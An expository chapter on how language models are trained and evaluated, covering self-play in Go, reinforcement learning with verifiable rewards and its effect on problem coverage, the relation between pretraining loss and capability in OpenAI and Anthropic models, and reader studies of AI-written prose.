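*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the probabilities in verbalized sampling add anything. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B's coverage was 93.8% with probabilities and 92.4% without, while GPT-4o's was 87.2% with them and 92.8% without. The questions called for factual lists, so the result doesn't settle whether the probabilities help with stories and poems, where Zhang and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

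## Experiments that train on checkable outcomes

A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won a game, whereas people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. When a program can check success, developers can reward success directly. The model then needs no human examples to imitate and can, in principle, become better than any person who might have supplied them.

### Go without human games

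In 2017 the AI company DeepMind compared the two kinds of training directly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. The table shows how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional played.

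| Training | Size of network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 20 blocks of layers | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 3 days | 20 blocks | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 days | 40 blocks | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The larger AlphaGo Zero network later won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a similar program whose training had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero came to choose some corner sequences that had been unknown to human players. It learned to handle ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn very early, only late in its training.

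Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search usually found a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss for one position was

(z − v)² − Σ π(move) log p(move),

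where z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's forecast of it, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's.

The second term is a cross-entropy loss, the same formula that trains a language model, but AlphaGo Zero used it to learn to predict moves better than its own instead of human moves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that human games are not the best target in Go, but it doesn't count against using cross-entropy to learn from a target.

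Improving the target required a search that could simulate the game exactly and score the result. The search also made play much stronger. Without it, the larger network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Language models have no equivalent of this search for most tasks, but developers can check some of their answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the signals they use (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits such signals with a central role in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1). The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common version works as follows:

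1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It raises the probability of the answers that beat the average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the comparison, which researchers call the advantage:

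A = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem.

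In its simplest form, the update is cross-entropy training on the model's own answers, with each answer's training step multiplied by its advantage, which can be negative.

As in preference training, the starting model's coverage matters. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct one, so training would rarely have a correct answer to reward.

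If developers keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the formula for the optimum is also the same, and at that optimum every correct answer is at least as likely as it was before training. A model should therefore improve at pass@1 without getting worse at pass@256.

### Better first answers, fewer solvable problems

Real training does seem to lose something. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, training started from plain base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of a model got the same prompt and sampling settings.

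The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

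A model given many attempts can also guess the right number, so the researchers checked the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

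They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. These answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that the base model could readily have written them, though the test covered only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct.

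This is good evidence that much of what RLVR adds is reliability. Reliability is still worth having, because someone who can't check 256 answers gains little from knowing that one of them is right.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one. A model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Distillation normally uses cross-entropy, so here imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reward training had narrowed it. But the imitation depended on a strong teacher, and much of DeepSeek-R1's own ability came from training with verifiable rewards.

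### Accuracy without the loss of variety

If RLVR only concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, sampling from the base model at a low temperature should produce similar gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They sampled from a 4-billion-parameter base model, approximating a temperature of 0.25 applied to whole answers. This did no better than greedy decoding on AIME, but on an easier test it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR, depending on the model.

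The approximation's long answers ended in repetition twice as often as ordinary samples did. Even so, the result fits the chess experiments, where a low temperature helped only when the most common move was a good one. On hard problems, the base model's most likely line of reasoning is often wrong.

The researchers then let the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens.

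| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base with substituted tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination kept nearly all of the improvement in first answers and solved more problems than the trained model in 256 attempts. It also solved more than the base model in 256 attempts, but that difference could be due to chance. Because it has to run both models at every token, it is more useful as an experiment than as a product.

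Most of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also tended to pause to check its work, but imitating this by inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned where a pause was useful, which the fixed rule couldn't reproduce.

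Yue and colleagues had tried simpler remedies. Raising the trained model's temperature recovered only part of the lost range. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. A stronger penalty had also failed to restore variety in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. The substitution experiment suggests that first answers can improve with less loss of variety, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary training can achieve this efficiently.

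### Skills the starting model lacked

Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion object that base models have already seen a lot of mathematics and code. An early reply, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025), trained for longer and on more varied tasks. It continued for more than 2,000 steps, periodically resetting the reference model in the penalty so that training could keep making progress. It reported gains even on some tasks where the starting model failed at every attempt. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites *ProRL*'s success with puzzles made of letters, but notes that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a model acquired a new strategy.

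Sun and colleagues therefore made puzzles that no model could have seen. They adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, inventing the puzzles and a programming notation for the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each test puzzle. Ordinary RLVR did not improve it, because every answer failed.

They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model had begun to produce complete solutions, though still less than 1% of the time. The researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate changed little for about another 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%. This is hard to describe as making a familiar answer more reliable, at least for any number of attempts a user could realistically make.

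*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The model first learned to perform individual operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, including pairs of operations it had never seen together, and the skill extended to longer chains. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. The experiment is direct evidence that, for this kind of skill, the training objective matters as well as the data.

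According to Yuan and colleagues' blog post on the work, the reward had to depend on combining the operations, because practising them separately wasn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry: practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably improve the combinations.

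A controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University helps explain why researchers reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points on problems longer than any in pretraining. An answer counted only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

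Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them at random. Through reinforcement learning, it learned which method suited which puzzle, and its accuracy on longer puzzles rose above 95%. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50–60% and never discovered the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard learning to chain more steps as improving an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill.

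Reinforcement learning is not a dependable source of original ideas under either description. In Sun and colleagues' tests with simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of the problems and some new combinations, but still did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

### Supplying the first correct answer

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what reinforcement learning can add depends on what the base model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in its samples, training makes them more common. If it can perform each step but seldom combines them, training may teach it to do so, provided it succeeds often enough to be rewarded. If it can't perform some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when they never sampled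 a complete solution.

A little imitation can give reinforcement learning the starting point it lacks. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string operations. Supervised practice at combining the operations brought accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.

Cai and colleagues used even fewer examples. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RLVR. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while standard RLVR lowered it by half a point. Part of the new ability came from the teacher rather than the model's own attempts.

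Another way to get past the first failures is to begin with easier problems. *h1* (2025) trained a model on progressively longer chains of school mathematics problems. On chains longer than any in its training, the trained model beat the one it started from, even at pass@128.

### Rewards for predicting text

Two methods from 2025 extend reinforcement learning to ordinary text by treating the next token as the correct answer. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), from researchers at Microsoft, the model writes reasoning before each prediction. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

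RLP, from Nvidia, instead measures how much the reasoning helped:

reward = log P(next token, with reasoning) − log P(next token, without reasoning).

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. If the reasoning raises the probability of the real next word from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit.

Both methods could be good ways for a model to learn to reason, since predicting the next line of a calculation often requires doing the calculation. But both still train the model to predict the corpus. RLP's reward is the amount by which reasoning lowers the cross-entropy loss, so it is just as high for correctly predicting a cliché as for predicting a brilliant sentence.

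RPT's reward can favour the most common continuation more than cross-entropy does. In the sentence about the cat, "mat" follows half the time, and "sofa" and "roof" each follow a quarter of the time. A model that always guesses "mat" earns an average reward of 0.5, while one that guesses in those proportions earns 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375.

### Qualities with no automatic check

A check covers only what its designer specified. Yue and colleagues read the solutions and found that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, scoring the intermediate steps made it less common to get the reward by invalid reasoning. But a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, or solve a different problem from the one the user had. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is important or that the proof explains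 why it holds.

Software can catch some faults in a poem or story by counting syllables, testing rhymes and searching for copied passages, but these checks don't measure whether the work is funny, moving or original. Sales and clicks are easy to count, but they measure popularity, which expert readers may not regard as quality. To train for these qualities, developers have to rely on human judgement or a reward model that imitates it, and preference training can amplify the errors and preference for the familiar in those judgements.

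Some other qualities do have checkable outcomes, but these arrive too slowly to be of much use in training. It may take ten years to find out whether a research proposal was worthwhile, and a company can follow only one strategy at a time. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero had the results of 4.9 million games to learn from in its first three days.

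## Loss and capability compared across released models

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about a model and kept the rest the same. Nobody can do that with released models, because each company changes the data, the network and the later training at once. But these are the models people use, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published how well many of their models predict text. Outsiders can now check whether the best predictors are also the most capable.

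### Test scores of 31 base models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, using 31 public base models and 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in three fields: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each field, the researchers also gathered roughly 100 million characters of raw text for the models to compress, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers respectively. They chose very recent text so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

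Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divided each model's total loss in bits by the number of characters. Suppose one model has a loss of 3 bits per token and averages 4 characters per token, while another has a loss of 3.5 bits and averages 5 characters. The second compresses better, at 0.70 bits per character against 0.75, despite its higher loss per token.

The 19 general-purpose models were given all the tests, and the specialised coding and mathematics models were given only those in their own field. The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93. (A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in an exact straight line as the compressed text shrank.) Within each field it was about −0.95. Overall scores predicted from the fitted line were typically off by 3.1 percentage points, and a change in prompt wording can easily move a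 score by that much. Two models with unusual architectures fitted the coding line as well as the others.

Compression tracked benchmark scores this closely only when the compressed text resembled the test. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark that draws on exams and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. For arithmetic problems that a model solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. A model's loss on one kind of text is therefore a guide to its ability at related tasks, and its loss on code may be a poor guide to how well it writes fiction.

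Some models scored better than their compression predicted. Alibaba's Qwen models did so in mathematics. They also predicted the benchmark problems suspiciously well, which suggests that the problems were in their training data. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than predicted, and the researchers suspected that DeepSeek had used private data similar to the tests, but could not check.

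Leaving out contaminated scores is reasonable, but it makes the linear relationship look more like a law than it is. Huang and colleagues call the relationship "a universal principle", but they tested only well-trained base models on tasks with short inputs. They did not test models that had undergone heavy post-training.

### Compressing pictures and speech

If compression measures something general, a model trained mostly on text might also compress other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. It compressed greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. These figures don't include the size of the model.

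Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed, so it had to infer the patterns in each picture or recording from the 2,048 bytes it could process at a time. That is fairly good evidence that predicting text teaches a network something about finding patterns in general. PNG isn't a very demanding standard, though, since LZMA2, a general-purpose method not designed for images, did slightly better, at 57.9%.

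The researchers also trained some very small networks on Wikipedia alone. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Small network, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 194.0% | 146.6% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |

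The larger of the two small networks compressed Wikipedia much better than the smaller one but compressed everything else worse, and it more than doubled the size of the speech data. A lower loss on one kind of data can therefore go with a higher loss on another, at least in networks this small and with such narrow training. These results also measure only prediction, and a model can compress photographs well without being able to produce one that people would want to look at.

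### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which he called log-perplexity. The company measures them on a part of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, one after another.

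The loss is an average over tokens, so small differences compound over a long passage. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, this makes the whole passage e²³, or about ten billion, times more probable. A proof or a long program also needs many correct steps in a row, which may be part of the reason modest improvements in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

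Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from lowering the loss, but concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say what they will be. Losses can therefore be matched to abilities in hindsight, but so far they have been little use for predicting particular ones.

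Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure of capability. Companies use different test text and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress outside pretraining, above all in reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. And as models approach the unknown entropy of the data, a tiny improvement in loss may represent a large gain in intelligence. Pachocki also warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found about mismatched text.

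Loss's weakness as a measure of reasoning matters most when comparing released models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post on the blog thezvi, writes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. By his account, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so the loss did not show it. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

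The published losses may also not be comparable across models, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and outsiders can't tell whether the figures correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One comparable figure comes from outside OpenAI. Microsoft used the same test text, with permission, and the same tokenizer, and measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

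In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 models for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, shows no matching acceleration in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's possible explanation, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. Loss tests a single guess at the next token, while many capability tests let a model reason at length before it answers. If recent models improved more at the single guess than at using long reasoning, their loss would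 fall sharply without an equal jump in the index. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual research.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to help set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss alone would be a poor basis for such limits. They disagree more about policy than about the facts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

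Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, this version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public index. The table shows Kaplan's figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). IT之家, another Chinese technology site, reports the same figures, slightly rounded.

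| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared. Within each company, the table shows higher scores with almost no change in loss. Scores rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude models and by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3.

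GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. However, o3 had extensive training in reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Better prediction seems to have helped, but reasoning training helped more, since o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss.

GPT-4.5 nevertheless disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scores 4 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Both could be true, since a model can have a higher overall score and still be weaker in one field.

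These figures show that a model's loss does not by itself determine how capable it will be. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. A base model that was much worse at prediction might have gained little from the reasoning training that improved o1 and o3. The index also cannot show whether reinforcement learning gave these models new abilities or made existing ones more reliable, because either would raise a score.

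Kaplan also argues that developers could make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining or by adding other objectives alongside cross-entropy. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. If Kaplan is right, a model with a mediocre loss may still be an excellent starting point for later training.

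### Anthropic's models in 2026

In the same charts, loss and capability agree very well for one set of models. Anthropic had not released the internal models in this table.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
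| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August internal model is out of order. The correlation between loss and capability across the seven models is −0.95, as strong as any Huang and colleagues found. Across the four OpenAI models in the earlier table, it is only 0.08.

Both results make sense if capability depends on both pretraining and post-training. In 2024 and early 2025, the companies were adding new kinds of post-training to base models that predicted text about equally well, so the differences in score came mostly from post-training. The 2026 Claude models probably had more similar post-training, and their base models were improving quickly. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch, and Fable 5.2, which predicts text better, scored 2 points higher.

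The correlation between loss and capability therefore depends heavily on the choice of models. Huang and colleagues compared base models, which have had no separate post-training, so the strongly linear relationship they found is not surprising.

### Fine-tuning can change the order

Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because the researchers decide what varies. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues used simplified datasets on which a model could reach the lowest possible loss. They found three ways to produce models with that loss but different performance on later tasks: training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger network, and changing the training algorithm.

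This is consistent with Gibbs' inequality, because two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways, and those differences matter when the networks are trained on another task. The models that did better had flatter solutions, where small changes to the parameters raised the loss only slightly. Cross-entropy does not distinguish a flat solution from a sharp one with the same loss, although the training algorithm may favour the flat one.

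Extra pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive, so later changes do more damage to what the model has learned. OLMo-1B is a small model trained on a very large amount of data for its size, and the effect may be weaker in models with a different ratio of data to parameters.

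*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) reports an even looser connection between loss and capability. It compares 26 networks trained on data spread across many separate holders with one trained on the same data in a single place. All had 16 million parameters. The 26 had perplexities between 216 and 384, while the centrally trained network reached 89 (lower is better). After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 26 scored between 50.0 and 53.1, and the centrally trained network scored 51.9, near the middle of that range despite its much lower perplexity.

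This result is weak evidence about large models. Großer and colleagues also fine-tuned five networks without any pretraining, and these scored between 50.9 and 52.6. At this size, the tests could hardly detect whether a network had been pretrained, let alone how well. The differences in perplexity did carry over to new text, since networks that predicted the original test data well also tended to predict the GLUE text well, with a correlation of 0.83. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning scores can hide differences between base models, but it does little to show that those differences are unimportant.

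### Why the correlations can't settle the question

The base models in these comparisons all learned mainly by predicting text. The comparisons can therefore show that models that predict text better tend to be more capable, but not how the same networks would have turned out with a different objective. Even a perfect correlation between loss and capability would leave this large gap in the case for cross-entropy. Filling it would require training networks of the same size on the same data with different objectives, as Korbak and colleagues did on a small scale.

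It is also hard to separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of other improvements. Larger networks, more computing power and better data all lower the loss, and they may raise test scores in other ways too. If larger networks were better at both predicting commas and doing arithmetic, for example, loss and arithmetic scores would be closely correlated across models. But a change that improved only comma prediction would lower the loss without affecting arithmetic.

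Time causes the same trouble. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability go together at OpenAI, but asks how much of this is because everything about the models keeps improving. Anthropic's 2026 figures illustrate the point. The month in which each of the seven models appeared tracks its score about as closely as its loss does, and nobody would conclude that the calendar makes models capable. (There is a plausible mechanism in the case of loss, which is why the correlation deserves more weight, but seven models can't separate the two.)

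The capabilities measured are also a narrow part of what people mean by quality. Huang and colleagues' benchmarks mostly have right answers that a program can check, and none tests whether a model can write well. OpenAI measures its loss on code. A strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores is useful to someone who wants a model to solve equations or fix software. But a model could improve steadily on both and still write the same story about a vanished woman named Elara, because neither measures that kind of repetition.

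## Reader judgements and measured sameness of AI writing

No program can check whether a story is good, so researchers have to ask readers. They can use software to measure how similar texts are, but they disagree about how similar is too similar. Both results depend on which models wrote the text, and most of the detailed studies used models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Trained writers against language models

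Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each one they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the required content. They earned $75 per passage and had no deadline.

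GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a second test, they also saw the imitated author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

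The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison and the share of choices that went to the AI passage. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
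| General readers | Closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. The researchers divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is [p/(1 − p)]². The experts' ratio of 0.13 therefore means that they chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one, not eight times as often.

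The trained writers agreed with each other moderately well about quality, while the general readers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. If the people who rate chatbot answers for preference training share the general readers' tastes, then even a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly would favour prose that experts reject.

### The same loss with different data

To fine-tune GPT-4o, Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Each training example was a request for a passage with that content in the author's style, followed by the author's original passage. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The researchers excluded the original passages on which the test was based from the training data, and found no verbatim copying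 from that data in the model's output.

Only the data had changed. In the fine-tuning data, requests for Rushdie's style were followed by Rushdie's own prose, which is like filtering the data in the earlier example down to a single excellent author. This is strong evidence that cross-entropy does not force a model to write badly.

It is less obvious why 20 sample passages in the prompt didn't have the same effect. A perfect predictor could almost certainly identify whose style the prompt described, but it might still produce a student's pastiche, because that is what usually follows an assignment like this in human text. Post-training had also given the prompted models a style of their own. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted passage, the less likely experts were to choose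 it.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict by removing quirks such as clichés, but its own analysis only partly supports this. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25.4%. Models trained on longer bodies of work did no better, which suggests that a modest amount of text is enough to displace the chatbot style. But the experiment included no base model, so it can't separate the effect of losing the chatbot's habits from the effect of learning the author's.

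The paper also tested imitation, a task a predictor should be best at. The AI passages beat those of other imitators, but nobody compared their quality with that of the authors' originals. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, one of the researchers was fairly confident that the style result would extend to longer works, because voice shows up quickly. Plot may be harder, since according to the paper, models of the time could not keep a narrative coherent over thousands of words.

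*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after the writers learned they had preferred AI passages, many said that the worth of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Chiang makes a similar objection, which a blind test of the prose can't settle.

### Reader studies from 2026

In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing. The human passages came from writers such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan, according to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude, the AI in the quiz, had also picked the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good.

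Claude wrote its own version of each passage, so a person had already decided what the passage would be about. The writers and models in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues also worked from a detailed outline. Neither test gives much evidence about the choices that most concerned Chiang, such as what should happen in a story and why.

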